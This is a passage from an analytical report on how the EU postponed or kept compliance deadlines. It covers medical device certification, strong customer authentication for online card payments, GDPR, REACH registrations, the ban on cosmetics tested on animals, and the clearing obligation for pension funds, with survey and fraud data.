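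Manufacturers improved less. In October 2022, 10 of 32 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete on arrival, before any review of the contents. In February 2026 it was 14 of 52, a slightly smaller share. The proportion of bodies that found fewer than a quarter complete did fall, from 47% to 29%. Clinical evaluation reports set out the evidence that a device is safe and works. In the evaluation, 71% of notified bodies said that over half of these reports were incomplete or inaccurate, although manufacturers had by then had more than seven years to prepare.

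Certification has not become faster either. About half of the notified bodies that certify both a quality system and a product say this takes 13 to 18 months from the signed agreement, and another 41% say it takes longer. In an earlier survey, 60% said 13 to 18 months, according to *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. The summary also attributes 58% of the time to manufacturers and 42% to notified bodies. Manufacturers complain that notified bodies interpret the same requirement differently, and the Commission agrees that practice remains uneven. Unclear expectations may therefore explain some incomplete files.

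### Did the qualifying dates make firms act?

If the conditions mattered, applications should have risen sharply near 26 May 2024 and fallen afterwards. The next table shows how much the Austrian National Public Health Institute's running totals rose in each four-month period.

| Four months to the end of | New applications | New signed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,411 | 1,631 |
| February 2024 | 2,763 | 1,271 |
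| June 2024 | 5,793 | 3,039 |
| October 2024 | 2,015 | 2,366 |
| February 2025 | 82, after a recount | 747, after a recount |
| June 2025 | 845 | 979 |

Applications doubled in the period that included the May deadline, then fell by almost two thirds. Agreements stayed high until the September deadline had passed, then dropped sharply. A steady trend cannot produce this pattern. The five notified bodies that joined between February and June 2024 can't explain why applications fell after the May deadline.

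Signed agreements for diagnostics also rose before a deadline and fell after it, on a smaller scale. Makers of the highest-risk tests, such as those that screen blood for HIV, had to apply by 26 May 2025 and sign an agreement by 26 September 2025. Across all diagnostics, manufacturers signed 149 agreements in the six months to April 2025, 472 in the six months to October, and 85 in the four months after that.

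Firms therefore respond to a qualifying date that has consequences. It helped that they knew about the May 2024 date more than a year in advance, and that Parliament and the Council did not move it. The data do not show how many manufacturers missed the date, because notified bodies count only firms that applied.

It is harder to tell whether the extension led firms to slow their applications before the qualifying date. The Commission's surveys show no lull in 2023, but the association's figures suggest there may have been one. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), its members received 4,949 applications in 2022 and 4,924 in 2023, even though the membership grew from 25 bodies to 32. Neither series settles the question, because the Commission changed its survey method in early 2023 and Team-NB's membership changed between the two years.

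Most firms seem to have continued towards certification after taking the qualifying step. A manufacturer that signed in mid-2024 could expect its certificate from mid-2025 onwards, and the total number of certificates rose by about 5,300 between February and October 2025, the fastest growth on record. Some of the increase came from renewals and amendments, though, and first-time certificates grew at much the same pace as before. The condition brought applications forward, but there is no sign that it made firms finish sooner. The falling workload at notified bodies also suggests that many manufacturers with signed agreements are submitting files more slowly than the bodies could handle them.

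A second queue for certification could form in 2027. A manufacturer of a high-risk implant needs its new certificate by 31 December 2027. If certification takes 18 months, work with the notified body should have been well under way by June 2026. Firms that signed with a notified body in 2024 and have kept working should be certified in time, but those that have yet to send a usable file could cause a backlog.

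### Shortages avoided

The main argument for the 2023 extension is that it prevented shortages, and the certificate counts support this. Notified bodies had predicted about 7,000 certificates by May 2024. They beat that forecast, issuing 6,978 by the end of February and 8,900 by the end of June, but only 4,942 of those issued by the end of April were first-time certificates. Without more time, thousands of old certificates would have lapsed with no replacement.

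In 2022 there were only 36 notified bodies, and a new one took more than two years to qualify. A firm deadline therefore could not have produced enough certificates in sixteen months, even if it had pushed manufacturers to work faster. Legislators created this problem by requiring new certificates before the system for issuing them was ready.

The number of patients who would have gone without treatment is much less clear. Some devices have close substitutes, but surgeons may have no alternative to others, such as small implants for children. The European Commission concludes that the extensions relieved the immediate risk of shortages but had "limited effects" on the underlying problems. It also concedes that it cannot credibly estimate how much the new regulations affected supply, because the EU has never had a complete list of the devices on its market.

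The evidence is incomplete and mixed. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a product if this could seriously harm patients. The evaluation counted about 40 warnings, which is few for such a large market. Roughly a third were for devices with no alternative. But national authorities had granted 750 exemptions that let particular devices be sold without the normal certification. These covered fewer than 750 devices, because several countries sometimes exempted the same one. Almost 60% of health professionals said they had faced shortages in the previous three years, but supply chain problems and the pandemic also caused shortages.

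Manufacturers predict that more devices will leave the market. The evaluation cites a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, which asked about "orphan" devices, those that serve small groups of patients. Of the manufacturers surveyed, 52% intended to move their orphan devices to the new rules, and 29% intended to move none. These are stated intentions from firms that chose to answer and that benefit if legislators fear shortages. The Commission warns of a similar bias in its own public consultation, where people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, the prediction is plausible for orphan devices, because the manufacturer has to recover the cost of certification from very few sales.

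### Harm that nobody can measure

The extensions also left patients relying for longer on devices that had passed only the older, weaker checks. The European Commission says that no major safety crisis has occurred under the new regulations. This is mildly reassuring, but PIP's fraud went on for years before anyone discovered it, so a few years without a known crisis do not rule out a similar case.

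Between 2022 and 2024, reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20%, while corrective actions such as recalls rose by only about 1%. If devices had become much more dangerous, corrective actions would probably have risen more, so better reporting is the more likely reason for the increase in reports. The Commission doesn't favor either explanation. It points out that most devices in use are still legacy devices, which makes it hard to judge what the new rules have achieved.

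The most useful comparison would be between the rates of serious incidents among legacy devices and among similar devices with new certificates. That would require knowing how many of each are in use and which ones were involved in incidents. The regulations provide for this through a unique identifier on each device and a European database, EUDAMED. But legacy devices do not need the identifier during their transition, and the database is years late. Its incident module was still not ready in December 2025. The postponement therefore removed some of the evidence that could have shown whether it was harmful.

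The period under the old directives provides no better baseline, because the EU had no combined statistics on device safety and authorities often lacked the staff to investigate incidents. Even now, fewer than half of the health professionals in the public consultation said they knew where to report a problem with a device.

Other parts of the new system have started to work. Authorities check more than eight times as many product samples as before, and they exchange information more often. The Commission scored the regulations' effectiveness in five areas, and only the monitoring of devices already on sale received a positive score. These gains come mostly from duties that were not postponed, so they are little evidence of whether the extra time for certificates was worthwhile.

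The evaluation should be read with some caution because the Commission was judging a law that it had proposed and helped to run. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality reviewer, did not examine the work, and the Commission published the findings together with a proposal that relied on them. However, the Commission states the evaluation's gaps openly, and its admission that the law's benefits are hard to measure is more credible because it is the institution that would most like to demonstrate them.

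### From more time to lighter rules

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. It called the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution" that could not fix the structural problems. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the risk classification of certain devices, end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and create special routes for breakthrough products. It also aims to make notified bodies' timetables more predictable and would change how the AI Act treats medical devices.

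Some of the Commission's proposed changes, such as predictable timetables, would make the existing checks work better. Relaxing the classification rules would reduce scrutiny of devices that move to a lower class. Ending the renewal cycle would remove a regular occasion for a notified body to re-examine an old product, although the body would still monitor the manufacturer. The Commission maintains that its proposal preserves a high level of protection.

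Pressure for the reform grew soon after the last qualifying date for devices, which was the deadline for manufacturers to sign their agreements. Less than a month after that deadline, on 23 October 2024, Parliament passed a resolution on the urgent need to revise the device rules. In November, nine governments, including those of Germany and France, called for reforms.

Supporters of the extensions can fairly say that the time was well used. The number of notified bodies rose by almost half, thousands of products gained new certificates, and the May 2024 date held. On this view, the reform corrects faults, such as high costs, that only became visible once people tried to apply the rules. Manufacturers in the European Commission's survey put the average cost of a first quality system certificate at about €642,000, of which notified bodies' fees would account for only around €43,000. The first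 figure comes from 25 respondents, but if it is even roughly right, more certifiers and later dates could not have solved the problem of high costs.

A critic would answer that extra time has now led to lower demands. Manufacturers' files are no more complete overall than in 2022, even though notified bodies have spare capacity. The Commission has proposed to ask for less rather than insist on better files. Firms that postponed the work could save money if the reform drops some of it, as the theory of waiting predicts, and manufacturers will remember this when they face another deadline.

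The evidence supports the critic's description better than it supports a claim that the extensions caused the reform. Even without the extensions, the Commission would have had to evaluate the regulations by May 2027, and the costs would have drawn complaints. If the EU had kept the May 2024 date, a sudden shortage might have led to even faster and less careful cuts to requirements. The extensions probably did affect who stands to gain from the reform. When the debate about reform began, thousands of legacy products still lacked new certificates, so their makers had good reason to press for lighter requirements.

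The reform is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree to the text. If the new rules take effect before the transition ends, some legacy devices will go straight from the old directives to the lighter rules, without having to meet the requirements the EU adopted after PIP.

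## Measured results: one deadline that slipped and two that held

Researchers can count certificates in medical device records, but they can't tell from those records how many injuries the new rules prevented. The evidence on online card payments is better, because banks record every payment and usually learn within months which ones were fraudulent. Supervisors let the deadline for new security checks on these payments slip by more than fifteen months. The EU kept its deadlines for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and for registering chemicals under the REACH regulation, and researchers and officials have since examined what firms did to meet them.

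### Why the payment industry missed its date

"Strong customer authentication" requires people who pay online to prove their identity in two of three ways: with something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). A thief who has only copied a card number should then be unable to pay.

The second Payment Services Directive introduced the duty in November 2015 and left the details to technical standards drafted by the European Banking Authority (EBA). According to the EBA's *Consultation on amending RTS on SCA and CSC under PSD2* (2021), the standards appeared in the Official Journal on 13 March 2018 and have applied since 14 September 2019. Firms therefore had almost four years' notice of the duty, and had the detailed rules for the last eighteen months of that period.

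By early 2019 it was clear that many firms would miss the deadline. Some said the project was too complex to finish in eighteen months, and others said the rules were unclear. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on its technical advice* (2022) accepts that the work was hard but maintains that the industry had enough time. EMA (2022), the trade association for electronic money firms, complains that its members paid far more than expected to meet standards that were already outdated when they were published.

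Compliance was difficult partly because no firm could achieve it alone. The check works only if the shop's website, the company that processes its payments (the acquirer), the card scheme and the customer's bank (the issuer) all support it. Supervisors had authority over issuers and acquirers, but not over shops or card schemes. Even a bank that was ready on time would have had to refuse its customers' payments to unprepared shops.

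Supervisors could enforce the rule and risk many failed payments across the EU, or overlook violations and damage their credibility. They faced the same choice as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

### Extra time in exchange for a plan

In June 2019 the EBA told national supervisors that they could, as an exception, delay enforcement, and in October it set 31 December 2020 as the end date for this leniency. No legislator changed the law, so the deadline was not legally postponed. The duty applied from September 2019, and a provider that skipped the check could still have to bear the loss if the payment was fraudulent.

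In return, each payment provider had to tell its supervisor which authentication methods it would use, submit a detailed migration plan and report regularly on its progress. The reports covered how many cards and merchants could handle the check, how many payments still broke the rule, and how much fraud occurred. The EBA also set deadlines for the supervisors' own tasks. Banco de España's *The implementation of strong authentication in card-based e-commerce* describes how the Spanish central bank collected plans from issuers and acquirers, tracked the main figures and held talks with merchants and card schemes, which it could not simply instruct.

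The EBA kept the December 2020 date despite the pandemic, but in early 2021 some national authorities discussed requiring the check for large payments first and smaller ones later, or applying the exemptions flexibly.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) moved its deadline three times. It first gave firms until 14 March 2021. It then allowed six more months because of the pandemic, as Out-Law's *Strong customer authentication deadline reset again* reported. The FCA announced the last extension, to 14 March 2022, in *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication*, citing "ongoing challenges" in the industry and the wish to limit disruption. British firms therefore got thirty months beyond the original date, about twice the extra time that EU firms got.

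### When compliance arrived

The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) shows how quickly readiness changed around the end of 2020. The table gives the median across member states.

| End of month | Cards able to use the check | Merchants able to use it | Payments that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 62% | 70% | 73% |
| September 2020 | 64% | 74% | 63% |
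| December 2020 | 91% | 91% | 60% |
| April 2021 | 98% | 96% | 11% |

Most of the missing equipment arrived in the last three months before the deadline, but compliance came later. In December 2020, fifteen months after the legal date, most payments in the typical member state still did not comply with the rule. Four months later, the share had fallen to about one in nine.

The theory predicts this kind of bunching if firms respond to the deadline rather than to the extra time. But a payment can't comply until every company in the chain is ready, so even steady work would have produced a late jump. The figures also start in June 2020, so they can't show whether firms worked hard or did nothing during the first nine months. They do show that most firms complied once the supervisors' tolerance ended, and that tolerance alone had not been enough to make them comply.

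A payment can also be compliant without a check, because the rule contains exemptions. A provider may skip the check for small payments, for example, or when its analysis suggests a low risk of fraud. Between December and April, the median share of payments for which issuers requested the check rose from 16% to 28%, while the share they exempted rose from 6% to 31%. Much of the improvement therefore came from lawful use of exemptions, which gives customers less protection than a check on every payment. The EBA also warns that some providers misreported their exemptions.

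Compliance was also incomplete. In April 2021 it stood at 89% of payments across the EU according to the report, or 87% according to the EBA (2021) press release. Some countries were well behind, although the EBA expected the figures to keep improving.

### Fraud before and after

As compliance rose, issuers' average fraud rate for online card payments fell from 0.12% of the value paid in June 2020 to 0.09% in December and 0.06% in April 2021, according to the EBA's report. The true rates are probably a little higher, since providers reported soon after each period, before victims had noticed every fraud. That affects every period, so it is unlikely to explain the decline.

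The fraud rate had already fallen by a quarter from its June level before the tolerance ended. Some firms had introduced the checks by then, but other factors may also have reduced fraud, and the EBA says only that the checks "may have" caused the fall.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a longer series covering cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which includes the UK. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that fraud fell from 0.036% of all card spending in 2020 to 0.028% in 2021, the lowest share since the series began in 2008. Fraud without the physical card, most of it online, fell by 12% to €1.28 billion even though total card spending rose by 12%.

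The ECB credits the checks for the fall in fraud but notes that lockdowns and reduced foreign travel made 2020 and 2021 unusual. The UK provides a rough test because it did not enforce the rule until March 2022. If the checks explain most of the European improvement, fraud should have fallen much less in the UK in 2021.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, puts losses from remote card fraud at £452.6 million in 2020 and £412.5 million in 2021, a drop of 9%. Card fraud relative to spending fell by 18% in the UK, almost as much as the 22% fall in SEPA as a whole. The biggest fall in the British ratio since 2016 came in the year before the British deadline.

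One explanation is that the pandemic and better fraud detection reduced fraud everywhere, which would mean the checks reduced it by less than the European figures suggest. Another is that British banks and shops had introduced many of the checks before they had to, partly because they also served EU customers. The annual totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also include orders by phone and post, which the checks don't cover. The Payments Association's *Guide to SCA Readiness* (2021) puts the online part at £376 million in 2020, about five sixths of the total.

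Comparing payments under the rule with payments outside it gives clearer evidence. In the ECB's data, card spending across borders within SEPA rose by 25.5% in 2021 while fraud on it fell by 16%, so the fraud rate dropped by about a third. When the acquirer was outside SEPA, spending rose by 21.6% and fraud rose by 6%, so the rate dropped by only 13%. Both groups went through the same pandemic, so the gap of about 20 percentage points is hard to explain if the checks did nothing. It isn't a precise measure of the rule's effect, though, because the figures include payments in shops and travel may have recovered differently in different places.

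The EBA found a similar difference between individual payments. In data it published in 2022, the fraud rate for remote card payments, measured by number of payments, was five times as high without the check as with it. This comparison could be biased in either direction. Providers exempt payments that look safe, which should lower the fraud rate in the unchecked group, but that group also includes payments to sellers abroad, which are riskier for other reasons.

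The figures also give a rough idea of what the delay cost. If remote card fraud had grown in line with card spending, it would have reached about €1.64 billion in SEPA in 2021, roughly €350 million more than the actual total. That would be the cost of one year without the checks if the checks caused the whole difference, but the British figures suggest they didn't. The victims mostly got their money back, at least in the UK, where banks refund almost all cases of card fraud. The delay also spared the payments that strict enforcement would have blocked in 2019. Nobody seems to have put a credible figure on those, although EMA cites card scheme data suggesting that more purchases were abandoned once the checks became compulsory.

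### Criminals adapt

The improvement in the UK did not last, as UK Finance's figures for remote card fraud show.

| Year | Losses | Cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £452.6m | 2.42m | £187 |
| 2021 | £412.5m | 2.43m | £170 |
| 2022 | £395.7m | 2.22m | £178 |
| 2023 | £360.5m | 2.13m | £169 |
| 2024 | £412.5m | 2.83m | £146 |
| 2025 | £423.5m | 3.20m | £132 |

Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reported that banks credited the checks for that year's decline in card fraud, but losses then rose again. Criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time passcode their bank sends, and use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance argues that the checks still reduce the average loss, which seems plausible, but there are far more victims.

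Criminals also route payments through places where the rule doesn't apply. The consumer group Which? reported that overseas acquirers processed 75% of British remote card fraud linked to online sales in 2024. In a joint report with the ECB, the EBA (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check. Losses on cards issued in the area rose 29% in 2024, to €1.329 billion. The two institutions still consider the checks effective against the kinds of fraud common when the directive took effect.

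This makes the delay more harmful than the loss in any single year suggests. A security rule protects people best before criminals learn to get round it. British losses fell in 2022 and 2023 and then started to rise, so the UK may have had less than two years of falling losses under full enforcement. The delay didn't necessarily shorten the time the rule worked, because criminals might have adapted sooner if the checks had come sooner. But legislators who postpone a rule aimed at a changing threat can't assume it will work as well later.

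The late start also delayed the evidence about whether the rule worked. The directive required a review by January 2021. The European Commission's *Report on the review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) explains that the evaluation took place only in 2022, partly because the checks had started late. It concludes that the checks were harder to introduce than expected but significantly reduced fraud.

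For similar projects, the EBA recommends a sequence of steps in which some firms can't start until others have finished. It also recommends placing duties directly on card schemes and merchants, and making merchants liable for fraud when their websites can't handle the check. These proposals address the problem supervisors faced in 2019 better than a longer transition would, because merchants have little reason to use the extra time if supervisors have no authority over them and they lose nothing by being late.

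### GDPR: a kept date and unreliable surveys

The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, entered into force in May 2016, and its Article 99 set 25 May 2018 as the date of application. Legislators never moved that date, despite plenty of evidence that firms were unprepared.

Much of this evidence came from companies that sold help with compliance. *The Race to GDPR* (2018), a Ponemon Institute survey paid for by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, found that only 52% of more than 1,000 companies in the United States and Europe expected to comply by the deadline. In July 2018 TrustArc, which sells privacy software, published a survey of 600 IT and legal professionals, 20% of whom believed their companies complied. *Championing Data Protection and Privacy* (2019), by the consultancy Capgemini, reported that 28% of 1,100 executives said they had achieved compliance. A year earlier, 78%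 had expected to be prepared in time.

The surveys probably measured different things, so the apparent collapse in compliance when the law took effect, and the slight recovery afterward, may not be real. "Ready" can mean that a firm has a budget and a plan, while "compliant" may mean that a lawyer would find nothing wrong. A manager who knows little about the law may be confident at first and less so after a proper audit. Respondents also choose whether to answer, and a sponsor that sells compliance services has a reason to publish alarming results.

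The sponsors' interests don't prove the numbers are wrong. Capgemini's comparison is useful because it suggests that firms badly overestimated their own progress, even though the pollster might have preferred them to sound worried. But legislators deciding whether to move a date should give little weight to a single percentage from such a survey. In the payments case, supervisors had counts of actual transactions. These came from the firms themselves and were imperfect, but they at least measured the same thing each time.

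Regulators weren't ready either. Shortly before the deadline, Reuters asked Europe's data protection authorities about their preparations. Of the 24 that replied, 17 said they lacked, or would at first lack, the money or legal powers to do the job. This survey has a different weakness, because authorities that want bigger budgets have reason to say they are short of money.

Enforcement started slowly. CNIL, the French authority, had said in advance that it would at first be lenient about new duties. In its first overview in early 2019, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, counted 206,326 cases, including 94,622 complaints and 64,684 reports of data breaches. Authorities in eleven countries had imposed almost €56 million in fines, of which €50 million was a single French fine against Google.

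The deadline did make firms act. Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored more than 6,500 popular websites across the EU. By the deadline in May, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and most sites that already had one updated it around that time. By then 62.1% also showed a cookie notice, 16 percentage points more than in January. Progress slowed noticeably after May.

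Many cookie notices fell short of the law about a year and a half after the deadline. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools. Only 11.8% met a few basic requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept and not ticking boxes in advance. The study doesn't cover the rest of the GDPR, such as security or the handling of employees' data, where outsiders can see much less. But cookie notices are about the easiest part of the law for a regulator to inspect, so there is little reason to think that firms did better elsewhere.

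### REACH: punctual dossiers with gaps

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, entered into force on 1 June 2007. It requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier must describe the substance's hazards and how to use it safely. Article 23 set three registration deadlines for existing substances, and legislators kept all of them.

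| Deadline | Main group of substances | Dossiers ECHA received |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more a year, and smaller amounts of some of the most hazardous | 24,675 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 9,084 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 33,363 |

To use these later dates, a company first had to pre-register its substances in 2008. This worked much like a conditional extension, but pre-registration was free and required only a few details. ECHA received about 2.7 million pre-registrations, yet by the final deadline it held only about 88,000 full registrations. Many companies had evidently pre-registered just to keep the option of registering later, or had misunderstood the process. The condition for medical devices took far more work to meet, so regulators learned more from it about which companies intended to comply.

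Nobody knows exactly how many dossiers should have arrived. ECHA had prepared for as many as 60,000 in 2018 and received little more than half of that. Some companies may have broken the law, but others had stopped selling the substance, and the forecast may have been too high.

The quality of the dossiers is better documented. ECHA checks that each dossier is complete when it arrives, but under Article 20 of REACH this check does not cover whether the data are adequate. Until 2016 the check was automated, so a company could pass by filling in every field, even if it gave a poor reason for leaving out a test. ECHA then added manual checks.

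German authorities reviewed the dossiers for substances produced in the largest quantities, most of them due in 2010, and found that 58% failed at least one of the requirements they examined. They published this in 2015, so many companies had had several years after the deadline to correct their files. ECHA's detailed checks found gaps in about two thirds of dossiers, but the agency often selected files that already looked suspicious, so the German review is the better guide to the whole group.

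Some of the gaps reflect scientific disagreement. REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort, and companies often estimated a hazard from data on a similar substance instead. Regulators rejected many of these estimates, sometimes when a company could reasonably have expected them to be accepted. Even so, companies had a stronger incentive to file on time than to file a good dossier. A company that failed to register lost the right to sell the substance, while a company with a weak dossier kept that right and might get a request for more data years later. The law originally required ECHA to check only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, a share the Commission raised to 20% in 2020.

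### What the comparison allows

The legal date of application held in all three cases. They differ most clearly in what authorities checked afterwards. Payment supervisors collected figures on actual transactions before and after their own deadline, and compliance rose to almost 90% within four months. Data protection authorities relied heavily on complaints, and ECHA examined a small sample. In those two cases, firms had documents ready by the legal date, but the documents often fell short of the law.

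Keeping the deadlines still had benefits. By mid-2018 REACH had produced hazard data on more than 21,000 substances. Many of the dossiers were incomplete, but regulators could only ask for improvements once companies had submitted them. The GDPR also gave people rights they could use immediately, as the complaints show. A delay would have postponed these benefits, and neither case gives reason to think it would have led to better documents.

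The payments case does not show that a supervised delay works better than a fixed date, because there are only three cases and the delays were not assigned at random. The payment rule also requires a specific technical step that computers can record millions of times a day. No similar record shows whether a company has a good reason to hold personal data, or whether its estimate of a chemical's toxicity is sound. Enforcing the payment rule from the start might have worked just as well, and the same close supervision might have achieved much less with chemicals.

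The decision to delay also depended on what would happen if firms weren't ready. With payment firms unprepared, purchases across Europe would have failed on the first morning, which put supervisors under immediate pressure to relent. A poor chemical dossier or cookie notice disrupts nothing on the day it is due, so authorities could keep those dates with little political backlash. Deadlines may therefore be more likely to slip when non-compliance is easy to see, and that visibility also makes it easier to supervise firms until they comply.

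## Case histories in which the postponed duty survived

Payment supervisors in the EU extended their deadline once and then kept to the new date. In three other fields, the EU postponed a deadline several times without repealing the duty. Two of those duties now apply. Cosmetics firms may not sell products tested on animals, and large pension funds must send many of their derivatives trades through a clearing house. The third, a safety review of the chemicals in products such as disinfectants and rat poison, was due to finish in 2010 and is only about half done.

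| Duty | Original date | Later dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals | 1 January 1998 | 30 June 2000, 30 June 2002, then 11 March 2009 for most tests and 11 March 2013 for the rest | Applies in full |
| Central clearing for pension funds | August 2015 | August 2017, August 2018, June 2021, June 2022, June 2023 | Applies to large users of derivatives |
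| Review of existing biocidal substances | 14 May 2010 | 14 May 2014, 31 December 2024, 31 December 2030 | About half done |

### Cosmetics tested on animals

Legislators adopted the sales ban in 1993 and set it to take effect in 1998. According to the European Commission's *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013), they chose that date as a political commitment, without any scientific estimate of when alternative safety tests would be ready. An alternative test has to pass validation, a series of trials to show that it protects consumers as well as the animal test does. If too few had passed in time, the Commission was to postpone the ban by at least two years, and it could do so without a new vote in Parliament.

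The European Commission used the power twice. *Commission Directive 97/18/EC* (1997) moved the date to 30 June 2000, and *Commission Directive 2000/41/EC* (2000), issued eleven days before that date, moved it to 30 June 2002. Both times the reason was a lack of validated methods, of which the Commission counted only three in 2000. Toxicologists and the EU's own validation laboratory controlled much of the missing work, so no single firm could have finished it. But firms also had little reason to hurry, because they could go on selling as before if the work ran late.

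The Commission nearly narrowed the duty in April 2000. It proposed to ban testing inside the EU but drop the ban on sales, as HBW Insight's *EU marketing ban* reported. A firm could then have tested its ingredients abroad and sold the products in Europe. Parliament's responsible committee instead asked for an immediate sales ban wherever a validated alternative existed, and a ban on everything else within five years, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2003). Parliament voted for this in April 2001. It also wanted firms that continued testing to print "Tested on Animals" across at least a fifth of the pack.

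The 2003 compromise restored the sales ban with two deadlines. The recitals, published on EUR-Lex, allow at most six years for most tests and longer for a few for which no alternative was yet under consideration. These few included tests of whether a substance harms fertility or causes damage after repeated exposure. Their deadline was March 2013, ten years after the law entered into force.

The 2003 law also changed how the ban could be postponed again. The ban would now apply "irrespective of the availability" of alternatives, as the European Commission puts it, so a delay in developing them no longer triggered an extension. If they were not ready in time, the Commission had to report this and could propose a new law, but it could no longer move the date itself. It also reported regularly on progress and had published ten such reports by 2013.

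The 2009 deadline took effect even though the alternatives were incomplete. The European Commission (2011) listed full replacements for four kinds of test, including skin irritation, but only partial ones for eye irritation, acute poisoning and genetic damage. For these last three, firms had to rely on existing data. The Commission later found no major negative effects.

The 2013 date was harder to keep. In September 2011 the Commission reported that the remaining animal tests still could not be fully replaced. It considered postponing the ban again or letting firms apply for exemptions for especially valuable new ingredients. It rejected exemptions partly because large manufacturers could gather the required evidence more easily, and postponement partly because any change "could seriously diminish determination" to develop alternatives. Kydland and Prescott make a similar argument about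 flood plains. Relenting would have solved the immediate problem but weakened the reason to prepare.

The record gives this argument some support. The Commission reports that three methods were validated before 2000 and far more after 2003, when the firm dates were set. Public money also sped up the work. The EU made about €238 million available for research on alternatives between 2007 and 2011, and the Commission and the cosmetics industry then put €25 million each into a joint programme. Science would have advanced in any case, so the deadline doesn't explain all of the increase. But an industry that expected another extension would have had less reason to pay half the cost of that programme.

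The deadline did not produce a full set of alternatives, even years later. According to the European Commission's *Development, validation and legal acceptance of methods alternative to animal testing* (2019), two member states reported that some small firms still could not put together a complete safety file for a new ingredient. The burden of the ban therefore fell mainly on firms that wanted to sell something new. In principle, consumers faced no added risk, because a firm may not sell a product it cannot show is safe.

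Animal testing did not stop altogether either. Until March 2013, firms could run the most complex tests outside the EU and use the results to sell cosmetics in Europe. Results obtained before the deadlines remain usable indefinitely. Most cosmetic ingredients are also used in other products, such as medicines and detergents. The Commission considers that animal tests done to comply with other laws, including REACH, do not trigger the ban.

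The European Commission (2018) found no inspection programmes devoted to the bans, because authorities enforce them mainly by checking the file that a company must keep on each product. A summary published by the European Parliament (2019) mentions one country that found three violations among hundreds of checks. Legislators had allowed exemptions where a widely used ingredient causes a health problem and has no substitute, but a later European Commission report records that none had been granted. After 2013 the Commission stopped publishing figures on animals used for cosmetics because such tests were now illegal, so it is hard to tell how much testing continued under other laws.

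### Pension funds and the clearing house

The EU's derivatives law of 2012 requires many traders to use a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a contract and collects collateral from both. If one side defaults, the clearing house absorbs the loss.

A clearing house also expects each side to cover its losses daily in cash, a payment called variation margin. Many pension funds use derivatives to protect themselves against falling interest rates, which make future pensions more expensive to fund. When rates rise instead, a fund's obligations shrink, but it loses money on the derivatives and owes the clearing house cash that day. Finding the cash is difficult because most of the fund's money is in bonds and shares. Legislators exempted pension funds in 2012 for this reason, as Matheson's *Proposed end to clearing exemption for pension schemes* (2022) explains.

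A pension fund could solve the problem by holding more cash, but that would reduce returns for pensioners. Otherwise, it needed a reliable way to turn bonds into cash, even in a crisis when many funds would need cash at once. The trade association PensionsEurope wanted clearing houses to draw on central banks for this, according to Global Trading's *European regulators extend clearing exemption plans*. The funds could open accounts and rewrite contracts themselves, but they depended on clearing houses, banks and central banks for a reliable way to convert their bonds.

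The exemption was to last three years, until August 2015. The Commission extended it to August 2017 and then to August 2018, because nobody had found a satisfactory source of cash. It then lapsed for ten months while Parliament and the Council negotiated a wider reform. Their 2019 law covered the gap retroactively, set a new end date of 18 June 2021 and let the Commission extend it twice, by one year each time.

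The early extensions mattered less than they seem to. According to *European pension funds must start clearing next year* (2022), clearing began for other financial firms only in 2016, in phases. Pension funds were exempt for almost eleven years, but a working system existed for about seven of those years at most.

The Commission reported on possible solutions and consulted a group of experts. In January 2022 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, concluded that the funds were largely ready, as Markets Media's *ESMA Says Pensions Should Clear Derivatives From 2023* (2022) reported. ESMA recommended giving them one final year to prepare. In its own report that June, the Commission agreed that the funds were largely ready but found that access to cash was still a problem, according to Mondaq's *Clearing for pension schemes*.

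The Commission nevertheless set the exemption to end on 18 June 2023. ESMA's *Implementation of the clearing obligation for pension scheme arrangements* (2022) links the extra year to the EU's wider strategy for clearing. This last extension could not enter into force before the old exemption ran out, so ESMA asked national supervisors not to prioritise enforcement in the meantime, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA public statement on implementation of the clearing obligation for pension scheme* (2022).

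A legal time limit and Brexit helped end the series of extensions. The Commission's power to extend the exemption expired in June 2023, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, so any further delay would have needed a new law. The EU also wanted to move clearing business away from London after Brexit, and pension funds would bring large volumes to EU clearing houses. Mairead McGuinness, then the responsible commissioner, said in a speech reported by IPE that those clearing houses had meanwhile made it easier for funds to borrow cash against their bonds.

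The UK had inherited the same exemption. Less than two months before EU funds had to start clearing, HM Treasury (2023) extended it by two years, to June 2025. British funds use similar derivatives and face a similar need for cash. The different outcome suggests that the EU's date held at least partly because of its legal limit and the EU's interest in building up its own clearing houses, rather than because someone had solved the technical problem.

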